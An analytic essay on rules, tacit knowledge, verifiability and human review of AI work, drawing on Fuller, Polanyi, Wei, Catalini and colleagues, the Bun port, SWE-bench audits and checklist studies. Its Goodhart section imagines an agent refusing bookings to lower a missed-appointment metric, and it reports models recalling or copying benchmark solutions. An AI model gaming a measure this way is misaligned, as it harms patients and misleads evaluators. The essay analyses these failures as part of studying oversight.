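Fuller replied with the example of local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. He thought nobody could tell from the word "vehicle" whether the truck was in the core or the penumbra, because people understand a rule only by asking what it is for. He made the same point with a rule against sleeping in a railway station. At three in the morning, a passenger whose train is late has nodded off sitting upright, while another man has settled down with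 a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger is asleep, yet the rule seems aimed at the man with the pillow.

On Hart's account, an automated workflow could apply the rule to clear cases and pass doubtful ones to a person. But an ambulance is plainly a vehicle, so software that referred only cases with unclear wording would keep it out. Hart could answer that the rule does cover ambulances and that they deserve an exception. The council can write one, but only once somebody has thought of it. Fuller seems right that somebody has to think of it, and that a person applying a rule may need to consider its purpose even when the case looks easy.

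### Rules for a stable world

How often a rule fails to cover a case depends on the circumstances in which it is applied. In *Rules*, the historian of science Lorraine Daston distinguishes between thick and thin rules. A thin rule, such as the rule that a bishop moves diagonally, is clear and allows no exceptions. A thick rule comes with examples, caveats and exceptions. Chess books from several hundred years ago contained thick rules, explaining that a bishop is worth more than a knight and then describing when to give up the bishop anyway, for example if the opponent seemed attached to the knight.

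Thick rules suit a changeable world because they prepare people to adapt. Thin rules work only where the future resembles the past and cases resemble one another. The clinic's instruction to text every patient the day before an appointment is thin. It works because someone keeps the phone numbers up to date and appointments normally happen as scheduled. If snow closes the clinic, the software will still remind everyone to come. The person overseeing the messages, whose role was procedural the day before, then has the same job description but must decide what to tell two hundred patients.

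Adding detail to a thin rule does not always make it harder to evade. Daston recounts that European cities issued detailed dress regulations for almost five hundred years. When they banned pointed shoes, tailors and their customers switched to buckles and rosettes. She sees the same contest today between legislators who close loopholes in the tax code and accountants who find new ones.

Societies have also given certain people the power to make exceptions. In England, courts of equity took on hard cases that the ordinary courts would have decided by the letter of the law, and in the United States a pardon can soften a sentence. Daston thinks people now tolerate this discretion less, criticise it as arbitrary, and want rules and enforcement to be predictable even if the world is not.

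She calls algorithms the thinnest rules of all. She includes machine learning, because a system trained on past data can fail when conditions change suddenly, as in a pandemic, or when its data leave people out, as with a collection of mostly male faces. Her warning about the data is fair, but language models fit the category less well. The clinic's team can give its coding agent a handbook of examples and exceptions, and the agent can draw on them. A thick rule no longer needs a human reader, though the agent may not read it as the team would.

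### What experts cannot write down

Handbooks are also limited by what their writers can put into words. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." He observed that a thorough schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace the skill of a driver. *Tacit knowledge* is what a skilled person knows how to do but cannot fully put into words. The economist David Autor argued in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) that Polanyi, in describing this gap, anticipated much of the history of computerisation.

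The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart developed a model of how people move from following rules to using tacit knowledge. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) illustrates the model with two nurses. A novice works through a checklist of items that could be specified in advance, such as vital-sign thresholds and medication times. An experienced nurse notices a change in a patient's breathing, colour or mood and adjusts the care, often before the monitors register anything.

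Between these two, advanced beginners start to recognize patterns, such as the sound of an overworked engine. Competent people choose a plan and use it to decide which details matter. Proficient people see at once what matters but still think about what to do, while experts in a familiar situation act without deliberating. A few experts reach mastery, where they experiment with new ways of working and sometimes change what their field considers possible. Mastery is open-ended in the sense used for the clinic's roles. An expert's fluent routine may not be, because an expert can meet a settled standard without being able to state it.

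The psychologist Fernand Gobet, a critic of the model, argues that experts rely on stored patterns and on searching ahead, and that the Dreyfuses badly underestimate analysis. If he is right, expert intuition consists largely of things that computers do well. Some philosophers think that conscious thought plays a larger part in expert action than the model allows. Rousse and Scapini reply that experts do return to effortful practice when they want to improve. Rousse has also written several defences of the model with Stuart Dreyfus.

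In *The Shape of Actions* (1999), the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguish two kinds of human action. People try to perform a *mimeomorphic* action, such as a golf swing, the same way each time. The right way to perform a *polimorphic* action, such as writing a love letter, varies with the social setting. A machine can reproduce a good golf swing by repeating the movements, but a love letter sent word for word every week soon stops being a love letter.

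Most jobs mix mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions. DevelopSense, a blog by a software tester, points out that drivers want every gear change to be alike and often let the car do it, whereas merging into traffic depends on what other drivers expect. In software, compiling a program is mimeomorphic, but working out what to test is not. Difficulty doesn't separate the two kinds, because some mimeomorphic actions are physically too complicated to mechanise, according to *Ways of Going On*, an analysis of medical skill. Polimorphic work is not always open-ended, since people greet a bishop and a toddler differently without rethinking what politeness is.

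Naur applied Ryle's ideas to programming. He held that programmers' main product is a *theory*, and that the code and documents are secondary. By a theory he meant an understanding that lets programmers explain the program, justify each part of it and see how best to change it.

One of his cases concerns a *compiler*, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. A team he calls group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group A gave them the annotated code, long discussions of the design and personal advice. In several important places, group B still proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure, even though the documents discussed at length the facilities that made the patches unnecessary. Group A spotted the mistakes instantly and suggested simple solutions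 within the existing design. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible under their additions but was no longer useful.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers go on running it, and that rebuilding the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible". A few cases from his own and his acquaintances' experience can't establish that much. Donald Knuth agreed that programming is theory building but called the impossibility an unproved assertion, in a passage quoted by the programmer Jimmy Miller. Knuth put his hopes in better documentation. A weaker claim still holds, that a newcomer with all the documents may make changes that work but damage the program.

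Naur made the strong claim because he thought that programmers must see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that nobody can reduce such resemblances to criteria. He compared them to resemblances between human faces, which people recognise without being able to say how, though computers now recognise faces too.

### Skills that machines learn without rules

Machine learning lets computers do things that nobody has written down rules for. Many people once thought this was impossible, so they concluded that no computer could have a skill whose rules nobody can write down. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins explains how a neural network starts with random outputs. Each time an output is better than the others, the training process adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to make similar outputs more likely. After enough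 repetitions, the network can read handwriting, although nobody has given it a definition of the letter A.

Chess shows that the old conclusion could fail even without machine learning. Hubert Dreyfus argued that grandmasters take in the whole board in a way they cannot fully explain, while a computer must work through possible moves and replies, which multiply too fast to follow. As Collins tells it, Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat a grandmaster. Computers needed only to become a little faster and better at estimating the strength of a position, and they won without playing as grandmasters do. Later systems learned the game in a day or two by playing millions of games against themselves. So even when people cannot explain a skill, a machine may learn it from examples or get the same result by other means.

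In 2014, Autor wrote that computer scientists were trying to overcome Polanyi's paradox with machines that learn from examples, inferring the rules people apply without knowing them. But he judged that the obstacles to replacing workers in tasks needing adaptability, common sense and creativity remained immense. He also thought commentators overstated how far machines replace people and ignored how far they complement them. Since then, systems trained on examples have learned to translate, hold conversations and write working software. The subtitle of Autor's 2022 reassessment, *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, runs from "unbridled enthusiasm" through "qualified optimism" to "vast uncertainty".

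The objection also applies to the regress of rules. A trained network ends the regress much as a trained person does, by responding to the case without consulting another rule. So even if a role is open-ended because no rule fixes its own application, that is not by itself a reason to keep a machine out of it. The claim that nobody can automate a role needs evidence beyond the claim that nobody can codify it.

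Wittgenstein's pupil still poses a problem, though, because a network also learns from a finite set of examples that can be continued in more than one way. People can usually rely on one another to continue the series past 1,000 in the same way because they share much of their training and everyday life. A network that has matched people's judgements on every past case might still differ from them on the next unusual one. This is a reason to test such systems on unusual cases, but a poor reason to assume that they fail.

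### What machines may still miss

Collins used to criticise programs built from hand-written rules for replacing membership of a society with mechanical rule-following. He now accepts that language models come closer to human *socialisation*, in which people absorb a group's language and unspoken understandings by living in it.

Collins argues that language models lack a narrow upbringing. Children learn in families and scientists in small research groups, where people talk face to face, trust one another and exclude most outside opinions. A language model takes in whatever is on the internet, where a crank's theory and a sound result may look much alike. Developers then correct it by having people rate its answers. Collins regards this as socialisation in reverse, with the moral basics added at the end.

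Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe how physicists who study gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes, chose to ignore a fringe paper. They relied largely on tacit knowledge that they had built up in conversation within their small group and that models do not have access to.

In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues gave several models a false report to write up for a physics journal. The report described the gravitational-wave detector LIGO detecting a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. Only one or two models noticed that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a black hole, because the signal's frequency would be too low.

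This evidence is modest because the prompt told the models that the discovery was real and asked for a paper, and the account includes no human group that faced the same request. In the same study, two physicists also marked an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 on more standard questions, and most of the marks were 7 or higher out of 10. The models seem to do well where people in a field have written down what they think, and worse where people share knowledge mainly by talking. At the clinic, the receptionists may all know that one patient's daughter reads his texts, though nobody has put it in his record. The clinic could narrow that gap by writing more down or giving the agent transcripts of its meetings.

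Collins's reply is about what machines can do, so he accepts that later machines could prove it wrong. When a referee complained that newer models had already made his paper out of date, he answered that Dreyfus's mistake about chess had still helped people understand how the winning machines worked. He thinks outside critics should keep naming what developers will never manage without some particular change, and that everyone learns something if the critics turn out to be wrong. This is a sensible research strategy, but it is a weak basis for reserving a job for a person.

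Rousse and Scapini also rely partly on capability. They describe Maya, a restaurant accountant with fifteen years' experience who used ChatGPT to build a system for analysing revenue in software she had never used. She could not have written its code, but she caught errors by comparing the results with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts. Some totals, for example, covered a whole fiscal year when she had asked for specific days. Rousse and Scapini see this as a sign of a new kind of expertise in directing AI systems. It is one anonymised case from a project that one of them led, and much of Maya's checking was procedural, since anyone can see whether two totals match. Her experience mattered more in knowing which totals should match and what to ask for.

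### Having something at stake

Another reply would hold even if machines made no more mistakes than people. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes *reckoning*, the calculation and pattern-matching at which computers excel, from *judgement*. Rousse and Scapini quote his description of judgement as "a form of thinking that is reliable, just, and committed".

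"Reliable" is about capability. Smith argues that a thinker with judgement knows that its picture of the world is only a picture, and corrects it when the world turns out otherwise. A system that cannot do this can be expected to fail in unfamiliar conditions, and people can test whether it does. "Committed" means that a person with judgement also cares whether they are right and what happens to others if they are wrong. Smith held that the AI systems of his time cared about nothing. Aristotle similarly distinguished cleverness, the ability to reach any goal, from practical wisdom, which also requires wanting the right goals.

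Commitment seems hard to check for. If a machine and a nurse made the same decisions in every case, including unusual ones, a hospital would have no reason, based on results, to prefer the nurse. Requiring commitment also excludes many people, such as the manager who clicks "approve" between meetings and may be reckoning at best.

Rousse and Scapini describe a stake in more practical terms. In their account, someone who delivers software promises that it will meet the need it was built for, and that they will repair it, listen to complaints and make amends if it fails through their fault. They leave open whether a future AI system could show convincing competence in such relationships, but hold that people should never hand over this responsibility completely, however capable the systems become. They cite Hannah Arendt's description of a full bureaucracy as a place where nobody is left to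 argue with or complain to.

That argument is about how people ought to arrange their affairs, so a better benchmark score would not refute it. It supports keeping someone whom the clinic's patients can call and who has the authority to correct mistakes. It does not show that this person must review each message, or would judge the messages better than the software. A manager who dreads the complaints that follow a wrong text could still read the code and not notice that it was about to send one.

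## Work that cannot be cheaply checked

Some machine-learning researchers and economists think machines take over a task once someone can check the results quickly and cheaply, while people keep the tasks whose results are slow or expensive to check. On this view, no role is permanently safe from automation, because the division of work shifts whenever checking gets faster or cheaper.

In an earlier version of this idea, Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane (2003) distinguished *routine* tasks, which follow explicit rules that a programmer can write down, from *non-routine* tasks, which don't. Computers could take over the routine tasks, but Polanyi's paradox kept them from doing much of the rest. Now that machines learn from examples, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, propose a different distinction, between work that people can measure and work that they can't.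 They argue that machines can take over any task that people can measure, however complex it is and however long people train for it.

### Verifier's law

A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a minute to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that many tasks, but not all, are similarly quicker to check than to do. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

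Wei's *verifier's law* holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He also predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. He gives five conditions that make training easier:

1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
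5. The check can rank solutions, so it shows which of two is better even if neither is perfect.

The conditions matter because of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model using a score, called a reward, that a check gives each of its attempts. Anyone who can check solutions automatically can therefore train a model this way. Suppose a coding agent tries a thousand ways to fix a bug and 30 pass the tests. Training then reinforces whatever those 30 had in common. If each attempt instead had to run at the clinic for a month to see whether fewer patients missed their appointments, a thousand attempts in a row would take more than 80 years.

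Preparation can make checking easier. Reading code line by line is slow, but with a good set of tests anyone can check a new program in seconds. But somebody has to write those tests first, and deciding what they should cover may be open-ended.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also notes that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they meet the first four conditions. Popular benchmarks therefore include few tasks that are hard to verify, and provide little evidence of how AI would do on such tasks.

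The first condition also differs from the rest because it depends on agreement between people. If the clinic's staff disagree about whether a friendly reminder is better than a curt one, a faster check won't help them.

### Two costs and the gap between them

Catalini and colleagues turn a similar idea into an economic model. For each task, they compare the *cost to automate*, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, with the *cost to verify*:

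cost to verify = checker's wage × feedback delay ÷ checker's experience

The feedback delay is the time before an error becomes apparent, which may be milliseconds for a typing mistake in code and years for a bad investment. The delay adds to the cost of checking even if the checker works for only an hour, because someone is liable for the error until it is discovered. Experienced checkers can often foresee a bad outcome, but they also earn more. A checker with three times the experience and four times the wage costs a third more per check.

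Firms use an agent for a task if the agent costs less than a person's wage, and they can check the result if verification fits their budget. The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that meet both conditions. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply, minus the share that people can afford to check.

An example with invented numbers shows how the gap can grow. The clinic has ten kinds of task. A person costs $20 per task, and the clinic will spend up to $10 on a check. In the first year, an agent costs $6 for the easiest task, $12 for the next, and so on up to $60, so it is cheaper than a person for three tasks. In the second year, these costs fall by two-thirds, and the agent is cheaper for nine. Checking costs stay the same, so in both years the clinic can afford to check the same five tasks, numbers 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10 in order of difficulty for the agent.

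| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is cheaper, check is affordable ("safe industrial zone") | 2 | 4 |
| Agent is cheaper, check is too expensive ("runaway risk zone") | 1 | 5 |
| Person is cheaper, check is affordable ("human artisan zone") | 3 | 1 |
| Person is cheaper, check is too expensive ("pure tacit zone") | 4 | 0 |
| Verifiable share | 20% | 40% |
| Measurability gap | 30% − 50% = −20% | 90% − 50% = 40% |

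The agent now does three times as many kinds of task, but the number that nobody can afford to check has grown from one to five. The gap understates that number because Task 10, which people can check but an agent can't yet do cheaply, cancels out one of the unchecked tasks. In the first year, the gap is negative even though one task goes unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the runaway risk zone itself as the source of danger.

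They expect competition to push firms into that zone, especially where firms don't pay for the failures they cause. As evidence that checking matters, they point out that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a user can judge in seconds. However, early systems also did these things fairly well.

The widening gap follows largely from the model's assumptions, since computing power appears in the formula for the cost to automate but not in the one for the cost to verify. Catalini and colleagues do allow for tools that make agents' behaviour easier to inspect, which would shorten the feedback delay. Whether those tools will improve as fast as the agents is an empirical question outside the model's scope.

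### Which roles gain value

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to adopt a "sandwich" in which people state the intent, machines carry out the work, and people verify the result and take responsibility for it. At the clinic, stating the aim and deciding on release would become more valuable, and people would probably no longer approve each command.

Directors work at the start of the process. They turn vague goals into limits that an agent can work within, settle conflicting demands, and decide when to step in. Underwriters work at the end, where they look for hidden faults and accept liability for what they approve. People also fare well in the model if they work under deep uncertainty, where nobody knows the odds, or if their customers want something because a human made it, such as live theatre or a hand-knitted scarf. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*,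 reports similar advice that workers move from routine tasks towards directing AI and taking responsibility for the outcome.

Catalini and colleagues think all these positions are precarious. When experts check an agent's output, their verdicts become data that a firm can use to automate the checking, which the paper calls the *codifier's curse*. Because of this and the loss of entry-level training, they expect a shrinking group of top experts to end up doing the checking.

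Their definitions make the verifier's role look more durable than it is. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a reviewer's question is turned into an automated test, they count it as execution. Human verification is then defined as whatever is still unmeasured, so some of it will exist until everything is measured. The clinic's reviewer can't tell from this whether the remaining work will fill a week or ten minutes.

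### Porting Bun

Agents can do a great deal when there is already an easy way to check their work. Bun is a tool for building and running JavaScript programs, and its developers originally wrote most of it in the programming language Zig. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that many of its crashes came from memory-handling mistakes, which another language, Rust, often catches before a program runs. He estimated that translating the code by hand would take three engineers a year. Instead, he had copies of Anthropic's model Claude translate about 535,000 lines in 11 days, with about 64 working at the busiest times. At list prices, this would have cost around $165,000.

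The old version of Bun showed what the new one should do. Bun also had tests with more than a million individual checks, written in a language that let them run on either version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) considers these tests crucial because they let the agents automate much of the translation. At least two other copies of Claude, instructed to find faults, reviewed each piece of new code without seeing the writer's reasoning. In one case they found that code that looked fine would release the same piece of memory twice.

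Sumner made the decisions that could not be left to the tests. He chose to translate everything at once, and to keep the new code similar to the old so that his team could maintain it. He spent about three hours working out a translation guide with Claude, then tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. When agents began undoing one another's work, he changed their instructions. At the end he confirmed that the tests were actually running and read much of the code. He then merged the new version into the project but did not release it, because he was not yet confident enough in it.

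Although every test passed, the port introduced 19 known faults. One arose because the Zig code did necessary work inside a safety check. Rust removes such checks from finished programs, so the work was removed too. Another fault made the program crash on certain text with an odd number of bytes. The old version had ignored the last byte, so Sumner's team restored that behavior without having to debate what should happen.

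The translation was therefore close to procedural, though technically difficult. Bun's developers had spent five years deciding how it should behave, and the agents could reuse those decisions. Sumner has a stake in his account because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

The checks for other tasks depend on judgements that nobody has settled, even though these tasks look just as easy to check. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects, each with tests that a solution must pass. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the original SWE-bench had vague problem descriptions and tests that were often too specific. OpenAI therefore had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original set and used their reviews to choose the 500.

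OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found the same faults again. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. Even if the other 362 problems in the set had no flaws, that would be 16% of the whole set.

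One problem involved making a diagram tool use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it uses. The tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, and many good solutions failed because they used another name. Another problem's tests covered three faults, but its description covered only one.

These tests were quick and inexpensive to run, but they didn't meet Wei's first condition, because experts would not agree that the rejected solutions were bad. The tests accepted a solution only if it used a name that one developer had chosen. METR found the opposite error when maintainers rejected changes that had passed every test. In both cases, someone had to look beyond the test results to find the problem.

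OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of them unsolvable, in some cases because the tests required the exact names the maintainers used.

### Easy to check but hard to solve

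AI may fail to learn a task even when its answers can be checked perfectly. In a blog post on the limits of verifiability, Alperen Keles gives the example of splitting a number into its prime factors. Anyone can confirm that 7 × 11 × 13 makes 1,001. But a wrong answer doesn't show how wrong it is, so a learner gains almost nothing from a failed attempt. In chess and programming, by contrast, a learner can compare two attempts and find out what made one better. Keles concludes that AI needs verifiable progress as well as verifiable answers. He exaggerates when he suggests that no factoring method is much better than brute force, but no publicly known method is fast enough to factor the huge numbers used in encryption on an ordinary computer.

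Factoring fails Wei's fifth condition, so it is a counterexample only to his broader claim that AI will solve everything easy to verify. Wei suggests that averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems can give a graded score. A trainer could try this with factoring by starting with small numbers, but a system that does well on those may have learned nothing useful about large ones. Wei also limits his prediction to tasks that are "possible to solve", which makes it hard to refute, because a defender can call any failed task impossible.

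Nobody would call factoring open-ended, since the standard is completely fixed, yet ordinary computers still can't do it for numbers that large.

### Rubrics and AI graders

Where no automatic test exists, people can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each, and have a language model grade work against it. The total can serve as the reward in training. For the clinic's reminders, a rubric might award points for giving the date, using plain words and sounding kind. This makes grading fast, and the scores can rank messages. But the rubric affects whether everyone agrees on what a good message is and whether the score tracks real quality. Research on criteria drift found that people often change their criteria once they see what a system produces. Keles similarly argues that two people would be unlikely to write exactly the same tests for the same software system.

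OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro offers some evidence on how AI graders compare with people. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Engineers reviewed the same 286, five to each task, and judged 249 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little, which were the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the AI-assisted review. Missing tests may be harder to notice than bad ones, because a reviewer first needs an idea of what the tests should cover.

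The comparison is limited because the engineers could consult the AI's analysis after forming their own view. They also saw only the tasks the filter had flagged, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checking a similar AI tends to share its blind spots, so their agreement creates false confidence. Sumner's experience only partly supports this. His reviewers were copies of the same model that wrote the code, and they still caught real bugs, though they and the tests missed 19 faults. But they could compare the new code with the old program, while an AI that grades a reminder for kindness has only the rubric and whatever it has learned about kindness.

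### When a measure becomes a target

Even a good check can stop working once people or machines optimize for it. This problem is called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy in 1975. Catalini and colleagues quote a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The clinic's number of missed appointments may be a fair sign of how well patients are getting care. But an agent told to reduce that number could refuse bookings from anyone who has missed an appointment before. The number would fall, and some of the patients who most need a doctor would no longer see one. Firms can do the same. Catalini and colleagues cite research finding that when regulators measured safety with a particular crash-test dummy, poorly coordinated organisations designed for the dummy rather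 than for safety more broadly.

Whether a check meets Wei's fourth condition, that it should track quality, depends on the attempts being checked as well as the task. A check may work well on ordinary attempts but badly on attempts that training has selected for passing it. Harder training makes this worse because it produces more attempts that pass without being good work.

OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could recall details of some problems, or their solutions, from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In one problem, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly specify. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that the setting had appeared in a later version of the software. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that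 some models had copied solutions from the projects' own histories. Scores can rise this way without any improvement in programming, so someone has to keep checking that a benchmark still measures what it was meant to measure.

### Unmeasured and open-ended work

Catalini and colleagues describe unmeasured work as work that people can't measure *yet*, often because measuring it is too difficult, too expensive or restricted by privacy rules. These reasons all assume that there is something definite to measure, and often there is. Such work is not open-ended just because it is hard to check. The bison and broccoli diet is hard to evaluate, but doctors could agree in advance on what would count as better health. The paper's examples of work that resists automation include an investor who backs new companies and waits ten years to find out whether the investments made money. Making money is a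 clear standard, even if the results take years to arrive.

Open-ended work can also be easy to measure. Newspaper editors can see within minutes how many people have clicked on a headline. They may still disagree about whether clicks are the right goal, and a week of popular but misleading headlines may change their minds.

If people haven't settled on a standard, they can't discover one by adding a new measurement. Someone has to choose what to measure, and that choice becomes the software's standard. A clinic could automate the wording of its appointment reminders by scoring each version on how many patients turn up. It would then have decided, perhaps without noticing, that frightening messages are acceptable if they increase attendance.

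Catalini and colleagues recognise that someone must resolve conflicts of value that no formula captures, but they group this with work that is only slow or expensive to check. The two are likely to change for different reasons. Better instruments and faster feedback may let machines take over the investor's work, but they won't resolve whether the clinic should frighten its patients. The clinic could still hand that decision to a machine.

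Unmeasured work can also grow. Catalini and colleagues argue that value moves to whatever machines can't yet do, and give the example of painters who turned to Impressionism and later to abstraction after cameras made accurate pictures cheap. The example also continues MacIntyre's history of portraits, in which painters kept changing their idea of what painting was for. In 1830, before photography was available to the public, nobody could have listed abstract painting among the tasks too expensive to check.

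## The case for making human review a procedure

Many psychologists regard judgement as a source of error, whereas the views so far treat it as what people add when rules or measurements are not enough. In these psychologists' studies, experts weigh the same facts differently from one case to the next, and years of experience barely help. If that holds for people who review software's output, a clinic that replaces an open-ended review with a fixed series of steps may be improving the review.

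### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. An expert can think over the facts, perhaps with colleagues, and reach a verdict, or someone can put the facts into a formula or table that always gives the same verdict for the same facts. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, after correcting Meehl's scoring of one study from a win for the experts to a tie.

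One of the studies, from 1928, covered 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. A sociologist listed 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were in each person's favour. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. They predicted success slightly better than the count did and failure much worse, and they left many cases undecided. In another study, a formula predicted students' grades from an aptitude test and their school record. College counsellors had the same information, plus several more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

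In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts with formulas at making predictions about the same people, on subjects including medical diagnosis, success at work, bankruptcy and violence. The experts always had at least as much information as the formula, and usually more. The researchers counted one method as better only if the gap was at least about as large as 60% correct against 50%. According to Grove and Meehl's summary, formulas were better in 64 studies, experts were better in 8, and the two were roughly level in the other 64. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' training and experience made little difference.

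Formulas seem to outperform experts largely because they are consistent. Even formulas that give every fact the same weight, or random weights, do remarkably well. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes follow a formula simple enough for a smart eight-year-old to work out.

Making review a procedure need not remove people from it. In a 1941 study of patients with schizophrenia, a scale combined 30 ratings, some as vague as a psychiatrist's impression of the patient's character. The scale correctly predicted 90% of remissions after electric shock treatment, while the psychiatrists' overall judgement predicted 52%. People may be good at noticing things but bad at combining them into a judgement. The clinic could have a reviewer rate each part of a code change, then use a rule to turn the ratings into a decision.

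All these studies needed an outcome that researchers could look up later, such as whether a parolee broke the law. The clinic could use the same method to test predictions about which patients will miss appointments, but not to test whether a reminder is too blunt, because the staff would first have to agree on how blunt is too blunt. Meehl's evidence is strongest for work where people have already agreed on the standard, even if experts do that work by feel.

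### Two underwriters, two prices

*Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, defines noise as unwanted variation in expert judgements that ought to be the same. Bias pushes judgements in one direction, whereas noise scatters them, so an organisation can be noisy without anyone noticing a pattern.

In their best-known measurement, underwriters at an insurance company, who set the price of policies, independently priced the same realistic cases. Executives had expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average price, as if one had asked for $9,500 and the other for $16,700. The price a customer is offered therefore depends on which underwriter happens to be free. The company loses customers it overcharges and loses money on those it undercharges, so the errors do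 not cancel out.

METR's maintainers may also have been noisy, since they rejected some human changes that their projects had already accepted. But the definition of noise covers only *unwanted* variation. Two referees who disagree about whether a proof matters may both be helping mathematicians decide what to value, and a rule that made them agree would end that discussion. At the clinic, however, a patient can fairly complain if a request to stop all messages succeeds or fails depending on which receptionist reads it, even if the question is open-ended.

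Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend habits they call decision hygiene. Assessors split a decision into parts, score each part separately on its own evidence, and form an overall view only at the end. Several assessors do this independently before they discuss it. They can still use intuition, but only after considering facts that might correct it.

### Checklists in the operating theatre

Surgery offers a test of whether fixed steps help skilled people whose work involves far more than following them. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including the patient's identity, the site of the operation and any allergies. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and someone reads the items aloud.

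Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to New Delhi. They compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and serious complications from 11% to 7%. The study had no control hospitals, so other improvements made at the same time could explain some of the difference.

Urbach and colleagues (2014) then studied a much larger sample of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and complications hardly changed. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation.

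Ontario's patients were already at lower risk, and three months may have been too short for teams to change how they worked. The reports of near-perfect use may also be unreliable. Levy and colleagues (2012) watched 142 children's operations at a hospital whose records showed that staff always completed the checklist, and found that teams carried out about four of its 13 items on average. A randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) found that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist helps when teams carry out its items, and that ordering teams to use one doesn't ensure that they do.

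### Seven steps for checking an AI

In *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), the chemist Olga Lavinda argues that "human oversight must be procedural". She points out that people may accept fluent text, trust a system because it seems competent, or defer to authority as an AI does. Her procedure tests an AI system on cases with known answers before anyone relies on its judgement, and each step guards against a particular mistake.

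| Step | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Work out the right answer independently | Taking the AI's agreement as proof |
| Keep one case that is known to be correct | Rewarding a system that finds fault with everything |
| Make a copy with one known error | Being unable to tell which change altered the verdict |
| Ask for a routine evaluation, then for a search for errors | Assuming that a system notices unprompted what it finds when told to look |
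| Recalculate the figures from the inputs | Accepting a plausible result built on a false premise |
| Find where the reasoning went wrong and quote it | Giving credit for a vague warning, or for spotting an error but not fixing it |
| Record the product, settings and time | Being unable to repeat the test after the system changes |

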